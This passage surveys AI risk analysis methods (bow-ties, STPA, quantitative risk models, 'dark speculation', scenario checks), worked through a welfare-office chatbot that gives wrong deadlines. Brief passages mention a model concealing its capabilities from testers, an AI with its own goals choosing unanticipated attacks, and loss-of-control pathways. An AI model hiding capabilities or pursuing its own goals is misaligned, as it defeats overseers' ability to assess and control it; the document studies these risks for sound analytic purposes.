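The office would write "the chatbot gives a wrong deadline" in the middle of the diagram and the causes, "model update" and "change in the law", on the left. A preventive control might be to have the chatbot copy the date from an approved table. Late claims and a longer telephone queue would go on the right, with a dated letter as a protective control for late claims. The diagram shows less of the logic than a fault tree, but a manager can read it in a minute. It suits a story in which several causes lead to the same event, which then hurts several groups of people.

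In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) had 35 developers at IBM draw a bow-tie for one risk that their team had tried to reduce. All of them worked on AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. Their controls included human approval, limits on what the agent could do and restricted access to data. Many of these controls reduced the independence that made the agent useful. The welfare office has a smaller version of this problem. It could stop the chatbot from answering any question about deadlines, but many of the claimants' questions are about deadlines.

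The developers also lacked reliable ways to tell whether their controls worked. This can be easy to miss in a finished bow-tie diagram, which shows a control that has never stopped anything the same way as one that works every day.

### System-theoretic process analysis

People can be harmed even when every part of a system works correctly. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that claims close on day thirty, the website closes at midnight as it should, and the identity check takes its usual two working days. A claimant who starts on day twenty-nine will still miss the deadline. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI systems.

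System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding such cases. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a system as a set of control loops. A controller, which can be a person or a program, takes actions to control a process and receives feedback about it. The controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and if that picture is wrong, a reasonable action can be dangerous.

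One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced false signals when they unfolded, as expected, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. So the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

The analysts first decide which losses and hazards matter, then draw the control loops. In the welfare office, the benefits manager controls the chatbot by writing its instructions. She believes the chatbot follows them, as it did until the update, but she gets no feedback showing that the model has changed.

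Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe, and all four apply to the manager:

- **Not taken:** she does not retest the chatbot after an update.
- **Taken when it does harm:** she enters thirty days for a benefit that still allows sixty.
- **Taken at the wrong time:** she enters the new deadline a week after the law takes effect.
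- **Stopped too soon or continued too long:** she removes a warning from the website while people who saw the wrong date still have time to renew.

In Thomas (2023), *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a statement of an unsafe action includes the controller, the type of error, the action and the context. The context is needed because a manager's failure to retest the chatbot is harmless in an ordinary week but unsafe when a new model has begun to answer claimants.

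Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. Here the manager doesn't retest because nobody told her about the update.

The method also produces requirements, because an analyst can restate a hazard as a rule that would prevent it. "The service gives claimants deadlines that differ from the law" becomes "the service must give claimants only the deadlines in current law". In case the first requirement fails, a second requires the office to detect any wrong deadline and reach the people affected while they can still file. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage, since the analyst can then overlook a better one.

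The STPA Handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. It omits references and points only to presentations at workshops on the method, so readers can't judge the claim from the handbook itself.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected the older methods of event trees, fault trees and bow-ties for their own work because these trace accidents to parts that fail and so overlook harmful interactions. Stamatelatos and colleagues would disagree, since they include human and software errors in fault trees and say the trees have been very good at revealing interactions between systems. Both may be right, because an analyst who has already thought of an interaction can usually put it in a fault tree, but STPA gives more help in thinking of it.

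STPA suits a story in which someone acts on a false belief, as in the pathway from RAND's Robot Insurgency games where the US government wrongly blames China.

### The register entry

Once the team has a pathway, it can record the risk in a register, where somebody will look at it again. An entry for the chatbot might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | After a model update, the chatbot gives claimants sixty days to renew housing benefit instead of thirty |
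| Cause | The new model follows the office's instruction less reliably, and the office does not test it |
| Consequence | Claimants file late, lose a payment and may fall behind on rent |
| Current safeguards | Reminder letter on day twenty, which gives no date; appeal |
| Assumptions | Claimants trust the chatbot's date; updates come without notice; letters arrive within three days |
| Evidence needed | How often the chatbot gives the wrong date; how many late claimants had asked it; how ten claimants understand the letter |
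| Owner | Benefits manager |
| Review date | 15 January 2027, or the day of the next model update if sooner |

The assumptions deserve as much attention as the cause. If the office asks late claimants and learns most never used the chatbot, the entry is about the wrong problem and the team should look at the form instead. The owner should be someone who can act, rather than a front-desk worker who may hear about the error first but can't switch the chatbot off.

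A fixed review date would not be enough here, because the developer could replace the model the day after the review. To hold a review on the day of each update, the office would have to persuade the developer to announce updates, or check the model's version number every morning if the developer makes it visible.

#### A test and a warning sign

The first item under "evidence needed" already describes most of a test. After each update, the office asks the chatbot about the renewal deadline and counts the wrong answers. The office should vary the wording and include cases such as a man asking on his mother's behalf or a claimant who mentions two benefits in one message.

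The test also needs enough questions. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong date in 2 per cent of its answers, and the errors are independent. The chance that a test of n questions misses the problem is then 0.98ⁿ. With 20 questions this is about 67 per cent, so a clerk who tries only a few and sees no errors has learned very little. With 200 questions it is under 2 per cent.

As a warning sign, the office could count claims that arrive between day 31 and day 60. A sudden rise would suggest that people again believe the old deadline applies, but by then they have already filed late. A daily search of the chat records for "sixty days" would catch the error sooner, while most people who received the wrong date could still renew.

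Near misses are informative too. If a claimant says on day twenty-eight that the chatbot told her sixty days but a neighbour corrected her, two steps of the pathway have occurred even though no harm resulted. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that analysts can update a fault tree with such near failures, and that the nuclear industry commonly monitors plants this way.

### Pathways for catastrophic risks

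The welfare pathway is short, and most of it happens in one office. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) tries the same kind of conversion on much larger stories. The paper covers six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, a sudden loss of control over AI, a gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between countries. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart showing where people could intervene. The flowchart for a sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction.

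Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions. The last column shows the labels for a gradual loss of control.

| Dimension | Question | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone mean to cause harm? | Unintentional |
| Competency | Does the AI do harm by succeeding or by failing? | Variable |
| Entity | Do people or AI systems cause it? | Variable |
| Polarity | Does it involve one AI agent or several interacting? | Several |
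| Linearity | Is it a simple chain, or are there loops and cascades? | Non-linear |
| Reach | Does it stay among those involved or spread to outsiders? | Among those involved |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a consequence of one? | Variable |

The dimensions are meant to point to remedies that work for a whole class of risks. If someone intends the harm, a developer can check who its customers are. For non-linear risks, Chin recommends techniques such as STPA.

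The labels are debatable. Chin's summary table changes the competency label for this risk from "variable" to "competent". The label for reach is also odd, since a worker could lose her job to an AI system she has never used.

In the pathway for a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. As capable systems come into wide use, people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford basic needs. Safeguards at the start of this chain are difficult because most people want capable AI. Chin therefore puts most safeguards later, in how society adopts the technology and provides for people without work.

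This is easier to discuss than a general fear of losing control, because a critic can object to a particular step, for instance by arguing that governments would support people who lost their jobs. But each flowchart covers only one way the risk could unfold, and Chin gives no probabilities or severities. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on the best way to model AI risks.

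### What conversion loses

Writing a short register entry means leaving out parts of the story. For example, an entry for Doug's AI-written divorce petition would probably read "chatbot omits local rules, and the court dismisses the petition". The writer could easily leave out that Doug blamed the judge, thinking it a minor detail, but it is why the developer would never hear a complaint from him.

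Details about people are especially easy to lose when the people writing the entry work on the product. The developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed paid more attention to risks that affected performance, adoption and clients than to lost jobs or users' privacy. The paper's examples of consequences in a bow-tie are incorrect outputs, security incidents and loss of user trust, none of which covers what happens to a user afterwards. All the developers worked at one company, so others may do better, but it would be sensible for a claimant to read the entry before the office files it.

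Slow harms fit the format badly because it requires an event. Chin writes that conflict between countries "could be triggered by any event", but that environmental damage has "no single event" that triggers the harm. Carlucci and colleagues raise the same objection to event trees, fault trees and bow-ties. If the chatbot works well and the office cuts its front desk by an hour every few months, no single cut marks when people who can't use a computer lose access. The team can choose a threshold, such as fewer than ten staffed hours a week, and treat crossing it as the event. The office can then monitor its staffed hours, but people will have been turned away before it reaches the threshold.

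The traditional methods also leave out feedback. Leveson and Thomas point out that these methods assume events do not loop back on each other, and an analyst who finds a loop in a fault tree has to cut it. An event tree that followed only the first 100 wrong answers in the telephone-queue loop on the futures wheel would miss the roughly 67 more that those led to.

People may also disagree about whether there is any harm to record. A finance officer might say that the legislature chose thirty days and that rejecting a late claim is the rule working as intended. A tenants' charity might say that thirty days is too short even for claimants who know the deadline. The "consequence" field has room for only one sentence, so whoever fills it in can decide the question without persuading the others. Carlucci and colleagues concede that different analysts using STPA would draw different control structures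 from the same sources, and say the method is meant to make such judgements open to inspection. A register can do the same if the entry records who disagreed and why.

Most of these losses are tolerable if the office attaches the original story to the entry. The manager can then reread the story at the review and check whether the table left out something that has since become important.

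## Estimating how likely and how costly an imagined event is

The register entry describes how the chatbot could hurt claimants, but not how many or how badly. The benefits manager has other risks on her list, such as a failing scanner and a shortage of interpreters. She can't deal with all of them at once, so she needs estimates to choose among them.

She can start by putting a number on each step of the pathway, and all the numbers here are invented. Suppose 200,000 people renew their housing benefit each year and the chatbot gives 2 per cent of them the wrong date. Half of those people rely on it. For 30 per cent of those who do, neither the letter nor anyone else corrects the mistake in time:

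200,000 × 0.02 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 600

If each of the 600 loses a payment of 900 euros, the yearly loss is 540,000 euros.

The manager can use the same chain to compare remedies. A letter that states the date might cut the last factor from 30 to 10 per cent, so that 200 people lose a payment instead of 600. A test after each update might halve the number of wrong answers, so that 300 lose one. Doing both would reduce the number to 100, protecting 500 people. That is fewer than the 700 she would get by adding the separate effects, because each remedy leaves fewer people for the other to help.

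The total also depends on whose loss she counts. The claimants are 540,000 euros poorer, but the office has kept the money, so in its own accounts the error looks like a saving. The 900-euro figure also excludes the consequences of unpaid rent, which for some families could be far worse than the lost payment.

A probability estimate needs to specify whether it applies to one person or a whole population. Each claimant has only a 0.3 per cent chance of losing a payment, but it is practically certain that at least one of the 200,000 will lose one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) warns that an assessor can rate a small, frequent harm as low or high risk just by choosing whether to count single interactions or the whole population.

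### Murray and colleagues' method

Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed a fuller version of this calculation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. They believe it would also suit biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but do not claim it works for harms such as bias or lost jobs. The chatbot case has no attacker, so it is also outside the method's claimed scope. It does have two other things the method requires, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm.

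Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations in their example. They drop unrealistic ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded military target, and keep those that past incidents show to be common, with a few new ones for variety. They admit that this favours attacks resembling earlier ones. The method could miss an AI agent that spreads a new kind of worm through self-driving cars, for instance. They consider this limitation acceptable because they look only 12 months ahead.

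The analysts then split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They divide the chance of success further into steps, such as getting into a network and stealing data, because an expert can judge a small step more easily than a whole attack. But if they use too many steps, they will leave out routes an attacker could take. Two experts may also picture different attacks, and multiplying their answers would then give a figure that doesn't correspond to any attack that could occur.

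The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if nobody used AI. Analysts base it mainly on incident reports and past rates. Without a baseline, they would blame AI for crimes that would have happened anyway. If telephone clerks used to give wrong dates that cost 150 claimants a payment each year, the chatbot has added 450 losses rather than 600. Loss of control has no comparable baseline, since it can't happen without AI.

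Experts review the baseline figures. To check that this review works, Murray and colleagues sent one cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities with the reasons for each. They had deliberately falsified three of the probabilities and their reasons, and he objected to all three. This suggests he read them carefully, but he was only one person, and the test doesn't establish that the other nine figures were right.

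Next, the analysts need evidence of what an AI model can do. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. They avoid any benchmark on which the best models already score close to full marks, because it can't distinguish between those models.

In the fifth step, experts estimate what criminals could do with a model, given its test results. For example, they estimate how likely it is that a criminal group could write a certain kind of malware using a model if a given coding task is the hardest it can reliably solve. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Their estimates form a curve, which an analyst can later use to find the likelihood for a new model without consulting the experts again.

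Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. This is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between.

Finally, a computer combines the factors in a Monte Carlo simulation. It draws one value for each factor from a curve fitted to an expert's range, works out the resulting risk, and repeats this many times. It takes all the factors in a single draw from the same expert, because one person's guesses tend to hang together. If an attacker can try several independent routes with success probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is

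P = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

With two routes that work 20 and 30 per cent of the time, this is 44 per cent.

The result is a statement such as "there is a 10 per cent chance that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion", which a regulator can compare with a limit. American aviation rules, for example, require any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues add that people can learn from a numerical estimate that turns out wrong. If a model predicts ten times the usual damage and damage stays at its usual level, someone should review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

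### Who should supply the numbers

For one risk model, the fifth step can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the danger in question, and few such people exist. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity experts can base their judgements on decades of breach reports and lists of known software flaws. Experts on biological attacks have hardly any record to draw on, so they have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore puts particular weight on training these experts to give well-calibrated estimates and on bringing out their disagreements.

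The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* did not settle whether "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in general forecasting, can help. Someone good at predicting elections may have no idea how much a chatbot would speed up one stage of a cyberattack.

Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts. They gave a model five invented profiles, such as a "Red Team Operator" who attacks clients' systems to test them, and averaged the five answers. The estimated risk rose with the difficulty of the tasks, as it should. When they gave the model two similar benchmarks, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The model's trend and reasoning closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts.

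This is evidence that the simulated experts are consistent, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Five profiles of the same model share whatever mistakes it learned in training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between five people would be. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites research in which language models came close to the accuracy of human crowds on questions whose answers later became known, and a study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and had a positive bias. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, ForecastBench, which compares human and AI forecasts, has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most here.

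Murray and several colleagues applied the method to nine cyberattack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They warn against basing decisions directly on the figures without further validation, because using language models as estimators is still experimental. This warning is right, though people tend to share a table of precise-looking figures more widely than the caution next to it.

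### When an average hides a bad year

The welfare calculation treated each percentage as a fact. Suppose instead that the experts give ranges.

| Factor | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants who get the wrong date | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Of those, people who rely on it | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Of those, people nobody corrects | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The number of people who lose a payment ranges from 60, if every factor is at its lowest, to 2,800, if every factor is at its highest. Both extremes are very unlikely, because three separate guesses would all have to be wrong in the same direction. In a simulation using the kind of rounded curve that Murray and colleagues fit to such ranges, about nine in ten results fall between 300 and 1,100 people, and the average is 650. The average is above 600 because the first range extends further above the best guess than below it.

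But the chatbot may not give 2 per cent of claimants the wrong date every year. Perhaps it works perfectly in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a bad update makes it give 20 per cent of claimants the wrong date. The long-run average is still 2 per cent of claimants and 600 lost payments a year, but in the bad year 6,000 people lose a payment, at a cost of 5.4 million euros.

The highest possible simulated result was 2,800, well short of 6,000. The simulation modelled the experts' uncertainty about the average, which is the same whether the error strikes every year or once in ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method is likely to underestimate the total risk when rare, extreme events do much of the damage, and they recommend modelling such events separately.

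The office's staff might cope with a dozen appeals a week, but not with thousands in a month. As the telephone queue grew, fewer people would learn of the mistake in time. If the share of uncorrected errors rose from 30 to 50 per cent in the bad year, 10,000 people would lose a payment and the yearly average would be 1,000. A manager who multiplied the ordinary values of each factor would miss this increase, because she would be assuming that the factors don't affect each other.

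Murray and colleagues make some assumptions of this kind to keep the calculation manageable. For example, they don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. They also point out that their estimates, which depend on a model's test scores, could all be too low if testers failed to bring out what the model can really do or if the model concealed it. They expect this possibility to matter more than any single number in the calculation.

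The method also doesn't give a total for all risks. Murray and colleagues found that experts could make estimates only for detailed scenarios, so they chose depth over breadth. In each scenario, they also assumed that an attacker had no chance of succeeding by a route they hadn't listed. Kaplan and Garrick meant their "other" category for these cases, and leaving it empty makes the result too low by an unknown amount.

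### Events with no record

Suppose the office has used its chatbot for five years without a bad update. If the true chance of a bad update is one in ten each year, the chance of seeing none in five years is 59 per cent, so the office's experience is unsurprising. But the conclusion it draws from that experience depends on its approach to statistics.

| Approach | Yearly chance of a bad update | Expected yearly loss |
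|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency (0 in 5) | 0% | 0 euros |
| Bayesian, with every chance from 0 to 100% equally likely at the start | 14% | About 770,000 euros |
| Cautious upper limit (95% confidence) | 45% | About 2.4 million euros |

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* describes three ways to estimate risk. A frequentist takes the data at face value. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and so never arrives at an estimate of zero. The third approach deliberately overestimates the risk, which the paper suggests as an option for harms such as a user's self-harm.

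The reliability of the 14 per cent estimate depends on the prior. A team that starts by treating a 90 per cent chance as just as likely as a 1 per cent chance will get a high answer after only five years. Records from a hundred offices with similar chatbots would give it a better prior. Some imagined catastrophes have no similar cases, so the prior has to come almost entirely from somebody's judgement.

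### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution that would regularly estimate the likelihood and cost of imagined events. The proposal is modelled on a terrorism insurance exercise. The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent insurers a description of a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs, even though no such attack had ever occurred.

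The proposal sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed story about an event in the third category, and the event then belongs to the second. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to the estimates for observed events, publishes the story with the new total, and begins another round.

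Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to include a point at which someone could have prevented the loss. A government could then plan for that point, for instance by having security services watch for attempts to buy certain materials after a suspicious request to an AI model.

#### The loss process

The mathematics is a standard model from insurance. The total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

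The number of catastrophes by time t, N(t), and the loss from each one, Z, are both random. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process, so the chance of one next month is the same whether the last happened yesterday or ten years ago.

The expected yearly loss is the average number of events in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. Bad updates that come once in ten years on average and cost 5.4 million euros each give an expected yearly loss of 540,000 euros, as before. The losses may be uneven. In the model, the office should expect two bad updates over twenty years, but there is a 14 per cent chance of none and a 32 per cent chance of three or more.

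#### Comparison with history alone

Let f₁ and s₁ be the frequency and average cost of observed catastrophes, and f₂ and s₂ the underwriters' estimates for imagined ones. The combined estimate is

f₁s₁ + f₂s₂

Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate. She knows the history and happens to notice a fraction π of the imagined risk, so she arrives at

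f₁s₁ + πf₂s₂

They call the difference, (1 − π)f₂s₂, her bias. On these terms, she always underestimates the risk unless she notices everything the others imagined.

But this measures her distance from the combined estimate, not from the truth. Suppose ordinary errors at the office cost 100,000 euros a year. The underwriters think a bad update comes once in ten years, which adds 540,000 euros a year, and the analyst accounts for only a quarter of that. The combined estimate is then 640,000 euros and hers is 235,000. If bad updates really come once in fifty years, the true figure is 208,000. By this measure her bias is 405,000 euros, but her estimate is only 27,000 too high, while the combined estimate is 432,000 too high.

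#### The assumptions

The advantage of speculation therefore depends mainly on the underwriters' judgment. The model assumes that their errors in estimating the cost of an event average out to zero, and that an analyst who relies on history cannot estimate the imagined events better than they can. Both assumptions may be wrong if underwriters tend to exaggerate whatever they have just read about.

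Carpenter and colleagues guard against exaggeration by separating the job of writing scenarios from the job of estimating their probability. They suppose that the agency writes an alarming story about a global disaster and that a calm group of underwriters gives it a very low probability. In their model, the method brings an improvement only if the underwriters become more sceptical as the imagined disaster grows. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, a single story can cause a false alarm severe enough for a regulator to delay or ban a technology. The danger is greatest in the early rounds, because one wild estimate of 30 million euros adds 10 million to an average of three rounds but only one million to an average of thirty.

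Other assumptions matter less. Real catastrophes can cluster, because criminals who discover a new trick will use it repeatedly, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks. Carpenter and colleagues accept this and say the model could allow for it. They also note that criminals may learn from published stories, and that an AI system with goals of its own might choose an attack nobody had written about. They suggest keeping some stories private, though that would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them.

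Carpenter and colleagues maintain that even biased speculation improves the evaluation of risk, provided it produces new scenarios. This is convincing for the list of dangers, which gets longer, but it doesn't follow that the estimate of total risk improves, as the office's figures illustrate. The argument is entirely mathematical, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether speculation is useful is to try it.

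### How imagining changes an estimate

Whether underwriters would exaggerate is partly a question for psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, studied a basic rule of probability, which is that two things together can't be more likely than either alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A wrong date caused by a bad update in December can't be more likely than a wrong date from any cause. But Tversky and Kahneman note that a specific case can be easier to imagine than the broader category it belongs to, and that a combination can seem more typical than one of its parts. People then rate the combination as more probable than the part, an error the two researchers named the conjunction fallacy.

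Even professionals can judge a detailed scenario more likely than a broader event that includes it. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its event was only one way the first could happen.

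Each analyst saw only one statement, however, so none of them contradicted themselves. The first group may not have thought of Poland, and the second may have learned something from the question. If so, the story corrected an underestimate, which is what scenario writers hope for. But other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, people could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up. One sequence was the other with an extra result in front, so it could never be the better bet. Many people still preferred the longer sequence, even though they had learned nothing new from the extra result.

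Imagining an outcome, even without added detail, can make people judge it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments, the first with 97 undergraduates. Before the 1976 American presidential election, some people imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Each group was more likely to predict the victory it had imagined. Because the groups' predictions about the same election differed, the exercise must have influenced at least one of them. Carroll's explanation is that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily. Later experimenters found the same effect with personal events, such as being arrested for a crime.

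These findings raise a problem for dark speculation. Using separate teams stops the writers from estimating the risk of their own stories, but the underwriters still have to read them. Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be rich in detail, partly because detail makes the cost easier to estimate. But each added detail makes the exact story less probable, and may also make it seem more probable. The Atlanta exercise avoided this problem because the insurers estimated only losses. A government needs to know the chance of any attack of that kind, since the chance of that particular bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero.

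An office could deal with part of this by changing the order of the questions. The estimators would first judge how often the chatbot would give many people a wrong date, from any cause. They would read the story about the update only after that, and judge what share of those cases it represents. The share can't exceed 100 per cent, so the story can't end up more probable than the category. Half the estimators could also read a version in which someone notices the error on the first day. If the two halves gave very different answers, the manager would know that the wording was affecting the figures.

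### Personalised stories

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks people about their lives and starts a story about how an imagined event affects them. Participants continue the story, and a language model suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

Two randomised experiments tested the system. In the first, with 1,007 people, some participants spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. In the second, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Others read a story by an expert or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another.

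| Effect of the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but they clearly changed people's views on policy only for satellites. In the science funding experiment, the effects were larger among people who knew little about the subject. The comparison with the expert's story is less exact in that experiment because the expert wrote about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. The subject of the story, as well as the personal details, may therefore explain the difference.

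Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt to people and what they wanted done about it, but didn't ask them to estimate its probability. The experiments therefore can't show whether personalised stories distort such estimates, although Carroll's result makes this likely enough to be worth testing. They do show that six minutes of writing can increase support for spending on a risk without any new evidence about how often it occurs. A benefits director who writes about losing her own home might become willing to pay for the dated letter, but someone else should estimate how many claimants need it.

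### Plausible or probable

Many scenario planners would object to most of these calculations. They think a scenario should be plausible, meaning that the reader can see how it could come about, but should not be assigned a probability. The British and Brussels teams left probabilities out of their sets of futures. Readers who learn that one future has a 60 per cent chance may prepare for it and ignore the rest, which defeats the purpose of writing several. Any future described in detail is also extremely improbable, so its exact probability is not very useful.

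A deeper objection, which Carpenter and colleagues themselves take seriously, is that probabilities make sense only when people can list what might happen. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King call it radical uncertainty when people can't. In that condition, giving one event a probability implies knowledge of the other possible events that nobody has.

But someone who refuses to estimate still has to decide what to spend money on. The scanner, the interpreters and the chatbot on the benefits manager's list are all plausible problems. If she judges them only by plausibility, she will probably deal first with whichever has the most memorable story, and the experiments suggest that memorability is a poor guide.

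People can rank risks without claiming much precision. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, participants distributed 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming cost-effective precautions. If an expert gives 90 points to "minor" and 10 to "catastrophic", the distribution shows a possibility of catastrophe that an average would hide. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues mention, also avoids precise estimates by placing pandemics, cyberattacks and other threats in broad bands of likelihood and impact.

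Plausibility is a better standard than probability while a team is collecting scenarios, because asking for probabilities early would exclude the rare catastrophes the team most needs to discuss. The team needs estimates when it has to choose which remedies to fund, but rough ones may be enough. Suppose printing the date in the letter costs 5,000 euros a year and prevents two-thirds of the losses. It pays for itself if the chatbot would otherwise cost claimants 7,500 euros a year, which is a little over eight lost payments. The manager doesn't need to know whether 60 people or 600 would lose a payment. A ban on the chatbot would be much harder to justify, because she would have to weigh the people it harms against everyone it helps, and a tenfold error could reverse the decision.

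## How earlier AI scenarios compare with what happened

The benefits manager's estimates all began with harms that somebody imagined. To find out whether imagining harms is worth her time, she could check whether the harms described in old AI scenarios later occurred. She would need some care, because a person who already knows the outcome can find a match for almost any event in a long enough list of warnings.

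### A fair test

Suppose that in January a welfare office lists 20 ways its chatbot could hurt claimants, and in December it compares the list with what happened. The office needs to date each scenario, because one written after the event isn't a prediction. It also needs to decide in January what will count as a match between a scenario and an event.

In one entry, the office might predict that a model update will make the chatbot give wrong deadlines. If the chatbot gives wrong deadlines in autumn because a clerk mistyped an instruction, the office has predicted the type of harm correctly but the pathway incorrectly. The office should score type and pathway separately, because a test that staff run only after model updates would not have caught the clerk's mistake.

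Vague scenarios do better when compared with what happened. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the detailed scenario AI 2027, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely.

The comparison should also count scenarios that didn't happen and harms that the list missed. Suppose 6 of the 20 harms the workshop listed occur, and staff record ten kinds of harm in total, including those six. Then 30 per cent of the scenarios came true, and the list covered 60 per cent of the harms that occurred. Adding 50 more guesses would probably lower the first percentage and raise the second. It would also help to compare the list with one made without any special method, because the workshop added little if a colleague could think of the same six harms in five minutes.

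A harm may also fail to occur because someone warned of it. If the office adds a test that catches three wrong answers before any claimant sees them, its scenario was right even though nobody lost a payment. But the office should have a record of those three answers, because otherwise a scenario writer could explain every wrong prediction as a harm that was prevented.

The choice of scenario can also bias the result. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a description of the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting almost all of it right, with a few exceptions: he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022; he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in late 2022; and he predicted a rise in AI propaganda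 that did not happen. This record is impressive, but the blog's author had worked with Kokotajlo on AI 2027. People also still discuss the 2021 scenario partly because so much of it came true, so a fair sample would include forgotten scenarios from the same year.

### The malicious-use scenarios of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) contains four short stories and a list of 19 types of threat. It followed a workshop at Oxford a year earlier. It covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so the period it considered ended in early 2023. The stories were not meant as definitive forecasts, and some of the threats were already occurring in a limited form when the paper was published.

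In one story, an administrator named Jackie looks after a security robot. An AI system works out from her online profile that she likes model trains. When she opens a brochure for a train sale, the brochure installs malware that steals her password for the robot.

Fraudulent messages that AI has tailored to their victims are now well documented. *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, describes phishing messages that refer to a victim's online history. *AI and Serious Online Crime*, a report for British police and security agencies, finds that AI-enabled phishing has accelerated substantially, though criminals' use of AI is still at an early stage. This evidence supports the first half of Jackie's story but not the second, in which the buyer of her password takes over a robot.

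A sensible person who read the security news could have predicted this type. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack by criminals, but researchers had already built a system that wrote tailored messages on Twitter. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62 per cent of respondents had said they expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

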